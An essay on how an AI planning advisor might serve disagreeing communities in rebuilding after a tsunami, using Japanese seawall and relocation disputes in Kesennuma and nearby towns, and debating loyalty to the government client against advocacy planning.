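# Whose values should an AI planning advisor serve when affected communities disagree about rebuilding?

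## What a reconstruction plan decides and where an AI advisor comes in

A reconstruction plan decides where people may live after a disaster, what will protect them, what happens to the land they leave, and who pays. After a tsunami, the people affected often disagree about whether to build a high seawall or keep the shore open, and whether to move uphill or return home. An AI planning advisor is an AI system that supports this process by providing information, gathering people's views, drafting options, forecasting effects or making recommendations, while people make the decision. Its advice will favour some people's wishes over others', so whoever builds or commissions one has to decide whose values it should serve.

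Most of the evidence comes from north-eastern Japan. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami onto about 500 km of coast. The Reconstruction Agency (2026), which Japan set up in 2012 to coordinate the rebuilding, counts 19,782 dead (including later deaths that officials link to the disaster), 2,550 missing and 122,053 homes destroyed.

The Japanese government first planned to spend about 19 trillion yen on reconstruction over five years, and later about 32.9 trillion over fifteen, according to the Reconstruction Agency's *Reflection on the Past Decade of Reconstruction Policy* (2023). Actual spending from fiscal 2011 to 2020 was 38.2 trillion yen, a broader total that also includes items such as bond repayments. Housing and town rebuilding took about 35% of the budget, and direct support for survivors about 6%. The Japan Times (2025) reported a further 1.9 trillion yen of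 projects for the five years from fiscal 2026, partly for areas contaminated by the Fukushima nuclear accident.

### From the wall to the hazard zone

In 2011, a Japanese government committee concluded that planners had prepared for a much smaller tsunami than the one that struck earlier that year, and had relied too heavily on coastal defences. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Report of the Committee for Technical Investigation* recommends planning for two levels of tsunami. A Level 1 tsunami is expected about once in 100 to 200 years, and walls should stop it to protect lives, property and the local economy. A Level 2 tsunami is rarer and on the scale of the 2011 disaster. The committee accepted that a Level 2 tsunami would flood the land, and put evacuation at the centre of planning for it.

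Estimates of the return period vary. The Reconstruction Agency's *Coasts (seawalls, etc.) and rivers* gives an interval of 30 to 40 years for a Level 1 tsunami on the Sanriku coast, the indented northern part of the disaster area, and cites the waves of 1896, 1933 and 1960. The estimates probably count different things (any damaging tsunami, or only one high enough to test the wall), but a resident who hears "once in a lifetime" will think differently about the same seawall than one who hears "once in two centuries".

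Ubaura (2017), in *Changes in Land Use After the Great East Japan Earthquake*, describes how many local governments turned the two levels into a plan:

1. Engineers set the height of the seawall so that it holds back a Level 1 tsunami.
2. They simulate a Level 2 tsunami with that wall in place.
3. Where the simulated water reaches about 2 metres or more, the municipality declares a hazard zone and bars new homes. Wooden houses are more likely to wash away above that depth.
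4. Households from the hazard zone get public money to move. Elsewhere people rebuild where they were, sometimes on raised ground.

A hazard zone does not evict anyone, and owners could still repair a house that had survived (Kondo and Lizarralde, 2021, *Maladaptation, fragmentation, and other secondary effects of centralized post-disaster urban planning*), but this was little help to a family whose house was gone. The zones were also large, covering about 11,000 hectares in Miyagi Prefecture and about 5,000 more in Iwate and Fukushima, according to the Reconstruction Agency's *Urban Development*.

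Ofunato put all its flooded land into the hazard zone, regardless of flood depth, mainly so that anyone there who wanted to leave could claim relocation money. It then graded the building rules by simulated flood depth, from a ban on homes where the simulation showed more than 2 metres of water to almost no restrictions where it showed none.

The main program for leaving the zone was collective relocation, a publicly funded move of a group of households to a shared new site. The municipality buys the old house plots, prepares land on a hill or inland, and sells or leases lots there. Joining is voluntary. The program dates from a 1972 law and had moved only 1,834 households by 2006, most of them because of landslides. After 2011 the government cut the minimum group from ten homes to five and covered the whole cost, and about 37,000 homes moved to 324 districts. Households that preferred to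 find their own plot could get roughly the same sum through a separate program.

The alternative was to raise the land under the town. Municipalities piled up earth until the simulated flood fell below the limit, redrew the streets, and gave each landowner a new parcel on the higher ground, whether or not the owner meant to build. By the end of 2022, about 72% of the land from such projects was in use. Preparing one lot, by raising ground or by relocation, cost more than $600,000, according to Kondo and Lizarralde.

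### A bay with three streets

In a hypothetical small bay, 150 households lived on three streets, each higher than the last, until a tsunami destroyed every house. The numbers below are invented, but Kondo and Lizarralde report that higher walls did make hazard zones smaller. The middle columns show the water depth in a simulated Level 2 tsunami.

| Seawall | Harbour Street (40 households) | Market Street (60) | Temple Street (50) | Households that cannot rebuild at home |
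|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 6 m | 3.5 m | 2.2 m | 150 |
| 8 m (Level 1 height) | 5 m | 2.5 m | 1 m | 100 |
| 11 m | 3 m | 1.5 m | 0 m | 40 |

Who has to move differs from row to row, though nobody in this bay has voted on it. Market Street has to move if the wall is 8 metres high but can stay if it is 11. Harbour Street has to move in every row, so a taller wall would not help its households rebuild at home. Raising Market Street by a metre and a half would also save it without the 11-metre wall, because the water there would then be only about a metre deep, but this would take longer. In Rikuzentakata, site of the region's largest ground-raising project, work was due to run until March 2021, ten years after the disaster.

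In Kesennuma, a fishing city that argued over its seawalls for seven years, the whole reconstruction plan also depended on the height and placement of the walls, according to a local politician's account, *Tsunami-Stricken Town Resists “Great Wall” Mentality*. Most of the old walls had stood 2 to 4 metres high. The new plan had walls of up to 14.7 metres, but 75% of the land that flooded in 2011 would still fall in the hazard zone.

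Where people live can also affect how tall the wall needs to be, since a tall wall protects only empty land once everyone has moved uphill. In the Akahama district of Otsuchi, the wall stayed at its old height by local agreement because of the hazard zone and the move to higher ground. According to the Reconstruction Agency, officials coordinated the wall with the town behind it at about 30% of the 621 coastal sites and made changes such as building it lower or along a different line.

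### Who decides what

The national government wrote the two-level rule and paid for projects on a list it had fixed. It set the wall's height together with the prefecture. The municipality drew up the town's plan, chose the ground level, and passed the hazard zone ordinance. Landowners decided whether to join a relocation and whether to build on the parcel they got back.

The central government had a strong influence on the plans, although the process was formally bottom-up. Municipalities sent their plans to the prefecture, which passed the funding requests on to the Reconstruction Agency. In Planning Magazine's *A Decade After Disaster*, the planning scholar Robert Olshansky says the levee plans were supposed to be guidelines but "ended up like mandates". Kondo and Lizarralde add that, in practice, towns could get money only by choosing from projects already provided for in national law.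 The towns paid no share of the cost, and critics told the Reconstruction Agency that some projects grew too large as a result. National taxpayers, who paid a special income tax for the reconstruction, were not represented at the town meetings.

This division determines which decisions an AI advisor can treat as open. An advisor working for the municipality would take the wall as given and ask where the homes should go, but if it worked for the prefecture, it would have to consider the wall itself.

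### Six tasks and the judgment inside each

An advisor could help with a plan like this by explaining it, gathering people's views, drafting options, forecasting their effects, aggregating the views and recommending an option. Each task involves a value judgment, even those that look technical.

Even when an AI advisor only explains a plan, which seems its most neutral task, it has to choose which fact to put first. "This wall will stop the tsunami that comes every century or two" and "a tsunami like the last one will go over this wall" can both be true of the same wall. According to the Reconstruction Agency, planning took time partly because residents and municipalities disagreed about how much damage to accept as a premise. By opening with one statement or the other, the advisor takes a side in that dispute.

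Gathering views means choosing whom to ask, how and when. A household questionnaire records one answer even if a couple disagrees, and a public meeting favours people who are comfortable speaking up. The agency's review therefore recommends individual interviews. It also finds that many survivors needed about two years before they could think calmly about a new home, and that people in rented housing outside the district were hard to consult. A quick online survey in the first summer would have been cheap, but ordering one would have meant deciding to go ahead before hearing these people's considered views.

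The menu is the set of options put before the people who choose, and drawing it up involves a hidden judgment about what is reasonable to ask for. Official slides by Ochi (2020) show three types of plan, all with a coastal dike in front. The homes move uphill, the land is raised, or a second embankment is built inland. The town of Onagawa decided early against a seawall because it would block the view of the sea, and chose offshore breakwaters and homes above the height of a Level 2 tsunami. An advisor that drew its options from the slides would not have offered Onagawa's plan.

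Forecasts contain a good deal of fact, but they are sometimes wrong, and someone has to choose which way to err. In the land readjustment projects, which redrew plots and streets, the expected population fell by about 15% between the first town plan and the final revision. At relocation sites that the public agency UR built for municipalities, the number of lots generally shrank by 20 to 30%. If a forecast is too high, the town maintains roads past empty lots, and if it is too low, some families find no lot when they are ready to return. A planner cannot use a simulation to determine which of these outcomes is worse.

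An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's rankings or ratings into one choice. Choosing a rule involves an unstated judgment about how much a smaller group's wishes should count. In Rikuzentakata's survey, 53% of survivors wanted collective relocation within the central district and 14.3% wanted to rebuild on the spot. A simple "most votes wins" rule would have disregarded the second group. The city had first planned only to raise the old centre. It kept that project and added six relocation areas around it. This served more people but cost more, which was easier to accept when the state was paying.

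Recommending a plan means weighing everything at once, for instance a year of delay against a plan that fits people better, or a lower risk of death against a view of the bay. An advisor may never state the weights it uses, but any single recommended plan implies some. An earlier question is whether the advisor should name one plan at all, since a tired official may simply adopt it.

### AI planning tools in 2026

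Some planning software has been in use for decades. Han, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents*, trace rule-based systems back to the early 1980s, including programs that adjust traffic lights in cities worldwide. The newer systems in their survey are mostly research projects. PlanGPT, for example, is a language model with access to local databases that helps draft policy and evaluate zoning. In mid-2025, Han, Ning and colleagues judged the field to be in its early stages.

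A year later, *AI is helping design cities. How should urban planners proceed?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026), which covers a review of more than 100 studies, reported that planners were increasingly exploring AI for flood prevention, images of future neighbourhoods and communication with the public. Exploring AI doesn't necessarily mean using it, so it is hard to say how much practice had changed. *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters* (Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao, 2025) finds that most of the relevant applications serve the emergency response rather than reconstruction. AI could take over parts of eliciting and aggregating people's views, through mediators that draft statements meant to be acceptable to people who disagree and stand-ins that answer in a person's place.

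An advisor that does all six tasks for a town rebuilding after a tsunami is therefore best treated as a proposal. Japan's planners used flood simulations, questionnaires and interviews to draw up their main plans, years before ChatGPT. Their cases show what an AI advisor would have had to deal with, but not how one performs.

### Preference, interest and value

Suppose a fisher from Temple Street opposes the 8-metre wall and wants the 5-metre one. She would be safer behind the higher wall, which lowers the simulated flood on her street from 2.2 metres to 1 and would let her rebuild at home. What should an advisor that serves her do?

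Her preference is what she would choose from the options offered, which here is the lower wall. If she were also offered an 8-metre wall with gates that lie flat until a tsunami lifts them, she might choose that instead.

Her interests are whatever makes her life go better or worse, whether or not she asks for it. The higher wall serves her interest in staying alive and keeping her address. But she also has an interest in her income and in being able to check the water from her window before she takes the boat out. That she would be safer behind the wall doesn't by itself show that she would be better off there, or that she is wrong about her own good.

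Her value is the standard she uses to judge the options, perhaps closeness to the sea. A neighbour could hold the same value and still want the wall, because he has small children and weighs safety more heavily.

An advisor that serves her preferences would record her "no". One that serves her interests would go through the flood depths with her, and a stronger version would recommend the wall over her objection. One that serves her values would look for a plan that keeps her near the water at less risk, possibly one nobody has proposed yet. Her "no" at a public meeting could reflect a preference, an interest or a value, so the advisor would have to ask her why she said it.

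## What residents disagree about when they disagree about a seawall

The reconstruction plan for the fishing city of Kesennuma contained 106 walls, 72 of them higher than what had stood there before. Residents who opposed a wall had different reasons. Some doubted that it would hold, or that anyone would come back to live behind it. Others accepted the engineers' figures and still didn't want to lose the beach. Some objected to who would pay, and some no longer believed what the prefecture told them.

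When residents disagree about a seawall, they disagree about facts, values, how to divide the costs, and whether to trust the process, and an AI planning advisor has to respond differently to each. Another flood map won't help a resident who minds losing the view, and someone who thinks officials had decided before the meeting won't be won over by a better-looking wall. To find out what lies behind an objection, the advisor can ask residents whether they would accept the wall if a new simulation showed that a lower one lets the sea into the school, or if they could still see the water. Some won't know and some will answer tactically, but the advisor would still learn more from their replies than from the original "no".

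The main English account of the dispute, *Tsunami-Stricken Town Resists "Great Wall" Mentality*, is by a local politician who writes as a participant. Official records and planning studies agree with it on seawall heights and the main dates, but they describe the Koizumi district differently and add a later dispute in the Naiwan district. The planning studies aren't neutral either. Toshihiko Abe, who wrote or co-wrote several of them, coordinated Naiwan's residents' council, and he describes drawing up its alternative plan himself in *Consensus Building Process of the Seawall Plan in the Inner Port Area* (Abe, 2017).

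### How divided the residents were

It is unclear how many people opposed the walls. *What Kind of Seawall to Leave to the Future* (Imakawa 2014) reports that by January 2014, officials judged that residents had broadly agreed to the plans on 67 of the city's 87 stretches of coast. Imakawa reported for a local newspaper, as did the writer of the English account, so the two sources may not be independent.

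Tashiro and Sakisaka (2015) also write, in *Model Analysis of Residents’ Consciousness Regarding Seawall Construction*, that most residents had accepted the plans. They surveyed 150 households in 2014 and used a statistical model to look for factors behind agreement and disagreement. Residents of Koizumi, the district with the tallest wall, were significantly more opposed than those in the rest of the city. In both places, residents who were more concerned about the environment tended to be more opposed, but the correlation was much stronger in Koizumi (−0.87, compared with −0.47).

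Koizumi's residents also scored higher on awareness of the protection a wall gives, so it is unlikely that they objected because they didn't understand its purpose. But 150 households, divided between a district and a city, are too few to tell what share of either opposed the wall. The correlations also don't show what caused what, since people who already opposed the wall may have come to care more about the beach as a result.

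In Shibitachi, a small port in the same city, residents ran their own poll and published the results in March 2013. Of the 564 people who replied, 35% backed the prefecture's 9.9-metre wall, 20% wanted 5 metres, 6% wanted the old height of 1.2 metres and 17% wanted no wall. The rest didn't know or left the question blank. The planned wall was the most popular option, but 43% wanted a lower wall or none, so supporters and opponents of the planned wall could both cite the poll accurately.

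In March 2020, when many of the walls had already been built, researchers surveyed 2,099 people in Iwate and Miyagi online. They asked respondents to imagine that the wall was still being planned and to pick the most and least important issues from sets of three. Harm to nature and the height of the wall ranked highest, almost equally, and the view of the coast ranked last. People whom the tsunami had harmed gave more weight to height. People who had seen a seawall in person gave height less weight than those who knew nothing about seawalls.

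In the English account, Koizumi's young people wanted the beach and their elders wanted the wall. But in the 2020 survey, older respondents were more concerned about nature and younger ones somewhat more about height. An advisor therefore shouldn't guess a resident's view from their age. The survey is limited because it included people who live nowhere near a wall, and because it covered what planners should weigh, not how people feel about living behind the finished wall. There is little evidence on how they feel.

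### Will the wall hold, and will people come back?

In the Akahama district of Otsuchi, many people died in the 2011 tsunami behind a 6.5-metre seawall. Residents who opposed a new 14.5-metre wall argued that the old one had hidden the sea. They said people would have known to run uphill if they had seen the water draw back from the harbour, and that a higher wall would make this problem worse. Charles Pomeroy, a retired journalist who lost his house in Otsuchi, reported their argument in No. 1 Shimbun, the magazine of Japan's foreign correspondents' club.

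This is a claim about what kills people rather than an expression of love for the sea, so evidence can count for or against it. The town of Taro, further north, had 2.4 km of seawalls at least 10 metres high, which had withstood several smaller tsunamis. In 2011 the water came over them and killed 166 people. In *Imagining Disasters in the Era of Climate Change*, Matanle and colleagues (2019) cite a hotel owner who, from his fourth floor, saw people milling about behind the walls despite the broadcast warnings. They think the walls gave a false sense of security. However, the first official warning was of a wave of 3 metres or more, so people may have trusted the forecast as much as the walls. In the village of Fudai, a massive wall and gate set further inland survived, and only one person died.

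An advisor could compare how soon people evacuated in places with and without a view of the sea. It could also tell Akahama's residents that some tsunamis arrive without the sea drawing back first, and that some seawalls in Kesennuma have acrylic windows. If residents still refused a wall with windows, losing the view would not be their only objection.

Several disputes in Kesennuma progressed after residents obtained the figures. In Shibitachi, for example, officials had said the height of the wall couldn't change. In September 2013 a citizens' study group obtained the prefecture's working data, which put the simulated Level 1 tsunami there at 7.5 metres. With the standard safety margin of 1 metre, a wall of 8.5 metres would be enough. The prefecture had chosen 9.9 metres because the wave was higher at neighbouring harbours and it wanted one height along the whole stretch, a policy choice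 that residents had understood as an engineering requirement. In March 2014 the governor agreed to discuss any height from 7.5 metres up, though residents had asked for 5 metres in a petition with 405 signatures.

At Oda-no-hama, a bathing beach on the island of Oshima, an 11.8-metre wall would have protected no houses and hardly reduced the area that a Level 2 tsunami floods. The prefecture argued that a car might be on the coast road when a tsunami struck, but in February 2014 it went back to the old height of 3.5 metres. Imakawa reports that this cut the cost from 3 billion yen to 800 million.

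In Koizumi, the simulations supported building the high wall. Critics said the 14.7-metre concrete wall would protect only vacated land, since the residents were moving uphill. When asked in 2012 whether they had simulated a wave like the one in 2011, officials said they hadn't, according to Miyagi Prefecture's summary of the meeting (2012). Miyagi Prefecture (2014) later simulated such a wave for five alternatives, which included rebuilding the old 5.5-metre wall and raising the national highway to serve as the barrier. In all five, the wave ran up the river and flooded the municipal hospital. With the old wall, it also reached the nursing home and all the local schools.

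This was a real answer to the critics, but the prefecture also required that any alternative leave the hazard zone largely unchanged. The city had drawn that zone assuming a 14.7-metre wall, so a lower wall was almost certain to fail this requirement. An advisor should report the two results separately, because flooding the hospital would endanger patients, while the change to the hazard zone is partly a matter of redrawing a map. It could also have suggested a lower wall with separate protection for the hospital, an option nobody tested.

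Some factual disputes can be settled without a simulation. A rumour spread in Koizumi that arguing about the wall would delay the move uphill. When a resident asked about it in July 2014, officials said it wasn't true. A member of the residents' association thought the rumour might have started two years earlier, when the association put the wall aside to concentrate on relocation. In the meantime, people may have kept quiet or backed the wall because they didn't want to delay their new homes. An advisor that residents could question in private might have caught the rumour early.

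Whether people will return is harder to establish, because they are still deciding and the plan affects their decision. Minami Kesennuma, a low-lying part of the city, had about 1,560 households before the tsunami. The city raised the ground by about 3 metres and finished about two and a half years late. At the end of 2020 the area had 501 households, 344 of them in one public housing complex, according to *Kesennuma 10 Years after the Tsunami* (2021). Some former residents didn't trust the site even after the city raised it, and others had got tired of waiting. An advisor should forecast the number of returning households as a range, estimate how much each year of delay lowers it, and ask the households again as the years pass.

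### Safety and the sea

Koizumi lost 43 people and 266 of its 518 homes in the 2011 tsunami. Miyagi Prefecture's minutes of the Koizumi meeting on 29 July 2014 record survivors' arguments for the wall. A man with 35 years in the volunteer fire brigade said two of its members had died. Another speaker had lost his house and then spent months working for his neighbours instead of at his job. A speaker from the shore said a few households still lived close to the water and several neighbours were still missing.

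They knew the wall's limits. One said it could never stop another wave like the last. But tsunamis in 1896 and 1933 had also killed hundreds of people in Koizumi, and he thought that stopping waves like those was the least his generation could do for later ones. The speakers kept returning to the word *anshin*, peace of mind. The city's goal was that nobody should die even if a tsunami came at night, and a wall protects people while they sleep. It also helps those who can't run. Among the dead whose cause of death officials had established a month after the disaster, about two thirds were 60 or older.

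Moving the houses uphill would still leave farmland, roads and the hospital upstream where they were. The salmon cooperative had lost its hatchery on the river, which had raised most of Miyagi's young salmon, and wanted a wall to protect the next one. Governor Yoshihiro Murai added that the tsunami had reached people 5 km from the coast, and that the special funds would be gone within a few years. A town that turned down its wall and later regretted it would probably never get another offer. In Tomezawa, also in Kesennuma, the residents themselves asked for a 14.7-metre wall, according to *Structures Assumed for Designating the Hazard Zone*.

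A younger speaker at the Koizumi meeting said their generation didn't want a seawall to protect them, and didn't believe it could. An older man replied that he couldn't understand this at all. The younger speaker had expressed both a value and a factual belief. An advisor could use the simulations to address the belief, but not the value. Both sides also believed they were speaking for later generations.

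According to the politician's account, high school students presented their own plan that evening, nobody listened, and the original plan went through unaltered. The prefecture never received the alternative plan shown on national television, according to the minutes, but it isn't clear whether that was the students' plan. The minutes also record a resident's thanks for improvements since the year before. Officials had taken up requests about the riverbank, the coastal forest and the tidal flats, but the wall stayed as it was.

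Both sides in Koizumi knew what they wanted, so an advisor should not try to correct either of them. Tashiro and Sakisaka suggest that raising environmental awareness could help the community agree on a greener plan. That may be true, but a public advisor that tried it would be campaigning for one side, just as it would be campaigning for the other if it showed footage of the tsunami to everyone who opposed the seawall.

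An AI advisor can look for a plan that satisfies both values, as the residents' council did in Naiwan, the old harbour district of Kesennuma. Naiwan had never had a seawall, and the council's members agreed among themselves to reject any plan that cut off the town's view of the sea, according to the Reconstruction Agency's *Building Consensus for a Port Town with a View of the Sea*. They then went through positions, heights and shapes for the wall with the prefecture's engineers, using models and repeated simulations. Takada and Nagahama (2020) list the changes in a study of Naiwan's "persistent dialogue", and Miyagi Prefecture's record of the talks on the wall's height largely confirms them.

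| When | Top of the wall above sea level | Height seen from the town | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 6.2 m | 4.4 m | The prefecture's first plan |
| December 2012 | 5.2 m | 3.4 m | New simulation |
| October 2013 | 5.1 m | 3.3 m | A stretch without housing stays open |
| Winter 2013–14 | 4.1 m, or 5.1 m with gates raised | 2.3 m | Flap gates replace the top metre |
| February–March 2014 | The same | 1.3 m | The city raises the ground by another metre |

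New facts reduced the wall's height by 1.1 metres, and flap gates reduced the height of the fixed part further. The governor had worried that something might jam the gates, so he allowed them only for the top metre, which is the safety margin. If they fail, the fixed wall is still as high as the simulated Level 1 wave. The gates cost more than concrete, but officials judged the expense worthwhile for the town centre's economy.

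The size of the reduction also depends on where the wall is measured from. The politician's account gives its height above the sea, which was cut by 18%, from 6.2 metres to 5.1. *Domestication of the Seawall in the reconstruction territories* (Kërçuku and Abe, 2024) gives its height above the street, which was cut by 70%, from 4.4 metres to 1.3. Both are correct, and an advisor should give both, because the height above the sea matters for safety and the height above the street matters for the view.

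Naiwan had advantages that Koizumi lacked, including a commercial centre that could justify expensive gates and a harbour whose shape made better simulation useful. Where no plan satisfies both values, the advisor should tell the decision-makers what people would lose under each plan and leave the choice, such as between a beach and a safer hospital, to them.

### Who pays and who gains

Two people can agree on the flood depths and care equally about the beach, and still disagree about the wall because only one of them pays for it. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the Planned Seawall in Koizumi* (Kaku, Kato and colleagues, 2014), written by graduate students at the University of Tokyo, compares building the wall with building no new wall. It takes the value of the businesses, farms and public works that a Level 1 tsunami would flood, about 12 billion yen, and multiplies it by the chance of such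 a wave in each year up to 2065, discounting later years. Including an allowance for the wall's value after 2065, it estimates a benefit of 3.8 billion yen and a cost of 24.5 billion, for a net loss of about 20.8 billion. Even on assumptions chosen to favour the wall, the net loss is 2 billion.

The analysis included no houses, because everyone was moving uphill, and its main figure excluded deaths. To break even, the wall would have to save 96 lives in a tsunami, more than twice the number Koizumi lost in 2011. The beach barely affected the result because its value came to only about 15 million yen over 50 years. That total applied an older study's estimate for a coastal landscape, 1,588 yen per household per year, to Koizumi's households and left out visitors and surfers.

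The most serious gap is that the students left out Level 2 tsunamis, while the prefecture's simulations, which showed the hospital flooding, used only a wave of that size. The students argued that a Level 2 wave was too unlikely before 2065 to change their result. That may be right for property, but their total doesn't account for a resident's worry about the hospital.

They also chose to count costs and benefits for Japan as a whole. If they had counted them for Kesennuma alone, national subsidies would have been a gain, and the wall might have looked worthwhile. According to the politician's account, the cost of the wall and its river dike later rose from a first estimate of 22.3 billion yen to 49.4 billion.

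In 2014 a resident asked the prefecture what benefits the wall would bring for its cost. Officials answered that they hadn't done a cost-benefit analysis for any of the recovery works, and that no accepted method existed for Level 2 tsunamis. One supporter of the wall objected to the question itself, because he thought a state's only job is to protect its land and people. His disagreement with the economists was about values, so a better estimate wouldn't have satisfied him.

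Another speaker asked who would maintain the wall as the district had fewer and fewer children. Officials said they couldn't yet give a figure for maintenance costs, but that a dike with an earth core needs little upkeep. Before the tsunami, their office had spent about 70 million yen a year on its 27 rivers and 42 stretches of coast. The students estimated 113 million yen a year for this project alone, using a common rule of thumb of 0.5% of the building cost. That may well be too high for an earth dike, but an advisor could still have compared the two numbers and asked the officials for a range.

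Delay also harms some people more than others. In Naiwan, the city couldn't decide how far to raise the ground until it knew the height of the wall, so families who wanted to rebuild there waited while others negotiated over the view. In such disputes, an advisor should list gains and losses separately for national taxpayers, the prefecture, the district and the households still in temporary housing. A single net figure hides which groups lose so that others can gain. Listing them separately also helps people see whether money would settle the disagreement, for example by paying for gates or for better temporary housing during the talks.

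### Whether anyone is listening

Miyagi Prefecture said that Koizumi had agreed to its wall at an information meeting in November 2013. Opponents called the approval a sham and circulated petitions. Officials then set up a working group on the details. The prefecture's plan for the group gave 14 seats to the heads and deputy heads of neighbourhood associations, six to cooperatives and similar bodies, and one each to two citizens' groups. Residents had asked for younger members but didn't get them. The group met behind closed doors, which most of its local members wanted.

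One of its members told the July meeting that 99% of people in the district's three parts agreed with the wall. This is hard to square with the 2014 survey, in which Koizumi was more opposed than the rest of the city. Silence at a meeting is also poor evidence of consent. Tashiro and Sakisaka found that residents had trouble voicing their opinions, and *Process of Residents' Participation in Disaster Recovery* (Hata, 2015) describes people who don't speak up because of local power relations and social norms.

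Silence is poor evidence of either consent or dissent. Governor Murai complained in 2013 that many people were asking him to build the walls and that the media never reported it. An advisor could let people give their views in private and publish how many did and how many did not. It should never treat the lack of an objection as support.

As in Koizumi, seawalls went ahead in many districts of Kesennuma before officials and residents had had time to discuss them properly (Abe, Hanaoka and Takeda, *Waterfront Design in Historic Cities*, 2025). On Oshima the two sides talked a great deal but reached a deadlock. *Landscapes of Reconstruction* (2015), whose author had been supporting the islanders since the tsunami, attributes this to their answering different questions. Residents wanted to begin with what kind of place they were rebuilding, while officials wanted to meet the safety standard,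 then prepare the land, and let whoever moved in think about the town.

At Uranohama, the island's main port, the prefecture wanted a 7.8-metre wall and asked for compelling reasons to change it, while residents attacked the official in charge at one meeting after another. Then representatives of local groups met officials at a roundtable. They took one question at a time, starting with whether the port needed a wall at all, and kept detailed minutes so that the talks could move on. They ended up with a 7.5-metre wall, set 30 metres back from the water, with earth and plants on the bay side and the land behind it filled to the same height. Residents applauded at the final meeting in July 2017.

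The thirty-centimetre difference in height is too small to explain why residents changed their minds after years of argument. The roundtable may have restored some trust. But the new design also moved the wall away from the quay and hid it from view on the land side, and residents could have welcomed those changes however they were decided. Only the politician's account describes the roundtable, and it doesn't show whether the process or the design persuaded them.

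Distrust is clearer in Naiwan, in an episode that the English account omits. The ground had been rising again after sinking in the earthquake, so in March 2017 the prefecture agreed to lower the wall by another 22 cm. In April 2018 the deputy governor told the council that the builders had used the old height. About half of the wall was already standing. The prefecture proposed three remedies, and on 18 May the council chose to have the wall rebuilt. At the same meeting, the governor announced that he would leave it as it was. According to Miyagi Prefecture's record of the talks on the construction error, his reasons were that rebuilding would cost 200 to 300 million yen and take time, that the higher wall was safer, and that some of the owners had said they could live with it. He spoke to reporters afterwards of a silent majority.

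These would have been good reasons if the dispute had been about safety or money, but they made people angrier. Akihiko Sugawara explains why in the council's statement on the construction error. Many residents had started out wanting no wall, had then haggled over 5 or 10 cm at a time, and had reluctantly accepted the result. The prefecture had always treated the council as the party it needed to agree with, but now it bypassed the council and appealed to the whole population. Officials kept publishing survey totals even though the council had repeatedly told them that this wasn't a question of numbers. The prefecture offered to raise the road and the building plots by 22 cm, which would have restored the agreed view, but the council declined, citing the owners' distrust as well as further delay and uneven plots. The governor apologized in writing, and at the end of August 2018 officials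 were still explaining an improved version of the offer.

An advisor that scored the options on safety and cost would probably have recommended leaving the wall alone, and residents would have seen it as another voice for the prefecture. People who distrust the process need things they can check themselves, such as open minutes, published assumptions, and a record of each side's promises. According to Sugawara, a prefectural employee noticed the error in March 2017, a year before the residents heard of it. An advisor that compared the construction drawings with the agreed height and sent every mismatch to the council and the prefecture at the same time could have revealed the error then.

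## Whom the advisor answers to

An AI advisor that caught a mistake like the one in Naiwan's seawall could tell only the prefecture, or both the prefecture and the residents' council at the same time. A prefecture that paid for the advisor would probably want to hear first and decide what to pass on.

An advisor answers to a party if it follows that party's instructions and the party can correct or replace it. That party could be the government that commissions the advice, or a group that has no planner of its own. Some people think the advisor should answer to no one because it only provides information, while others think it should answer to the public as a whole.

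### The government that commissions the advice

The argument for loyalty to the client starts from elections:

1. Voters can remove a governor or a mayor, but they can't remove an AI system.
2. An advisor that pursues aims its government hasn't approved takes part of the decision away from people whom voters can remove.
3. So the advisor should follow the government's instructions, and argue for the government's plan if asked to.

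But voters can judge a decision only if they know which alternatives the government rejected. An advisor that hides those alternatives on instruction weakens voters' control over the government, which was supposed to justify the advisor's obedience. A defender of loyalty can reply that an advisor can accept the government's choice of plan without hiding anything, just as a civil servant can draft a policy she dislikes and still refuse to falsify the figures. This seems right, but it makes loyalty conditional, and someone has to write down the conditions.

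It can also be unclear which government the advisor should be loyal to. Oya, a district of about 3,700 people in Kesennuma, had a sandy beach a kilometre long. The tsunami and the sinking ground destroyed most of it, and officials planned a 9.8-metre wall on what was left. Miura (2022), who helped organize the campaign to save the beach, describes it in *Seawalls and Citizens' Activities*. Two prefectural departments and the national Forestry Agency each managed a stretch of the shore, and a national ministry owned the highway behind it.

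In November 2012 the residents gave the mayor a petition and their own plan. He told them that the city also doubted whether sand would stay in front of the wall, and that proof of what residents wanted would help the city persuade the other agencies. Both the city and the prefecture had elected governments, but an advisor loyal to the city might have helped residents make their case, while one loyal to the prefecture would have defended the wall.

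### A planner for people who have none

In the 1960s, American cities were clearing poor neighbourhoods for redevelopment. Davidoff (1965), in *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning*, argued that planners couldn't stay neutral about this, because any plan they recommend depends on what they want to achieve. He wrote that "the right course of action is always a matter of choice, never of fact." Different groups wanted different things, but usually only one agency drew up a plan, so everyone else could only accept or reject it. Davidoff concluded that other groups should have their own planners, who would draft rival plans and argue for them as a lawyer argues for a client. He thought organizations representing low-income families needed this help most.

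Davidoff expected the official plan to improve as well. An agency has little reason to invent good alternatives to its own proposal, whereas its opponents would believe in the ones they put forward. They would also look for bias in the agency's figures, and they would have to come up with something better than the plan they disliked. Davidoff did not want the agency's own planners to be neutral either. Marris (1994) points out in *Advocacy Planning as a Bridge Between the Professional and the Political* that Davidoff's advocate could also speak for a government or a political party. On this view, a prefecture's advisor may argue as hard as it likes for a high wall, as long as the wall's opponents have an advisor too.

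Two districts of Kesennuma had something close to this. In Naiwan, the city gave the residents' council a professional coordinator so that members could propose their own designs as well as comment on the prefecture's. According to the Reconstruction Agency, public money also paid for the council's secretariat and for its models and computer images. In Oya, a committee of 30 residents, most of them under 50, kept officials out of its talks until it had finished its plan.

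The Oya committee wanted to raise the coastal highway so that it could also serve as the seawall, set further back from the sea. Officials said this was almost impossible because roads and coastal defences had separate budgets, and asked the committee to give up the idea. The committee persisted, and in July 2016 the agencies and residents agreed on a raised highway and a beach as wide as before the tsunami. An advisor working only from the official rules would have recommended dropping the idea.

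Sager (2022), in *Advocacy planning*, looked for well-documented cases worldwide between 1980 and 2020 and found twenty. Communities achieved their goals at least in part in the great majority of them. That is encouraging, but twenty cases published in English over forty years aren't many, and researchers may be more inclined to write about successes. The advocates in Sager's cases come from outside the community they help. They include Hezbollah and the South African Communist Party, which had aims of their own. An AI advocate would also come from outside, quite possibly from a company that also sells to governments.

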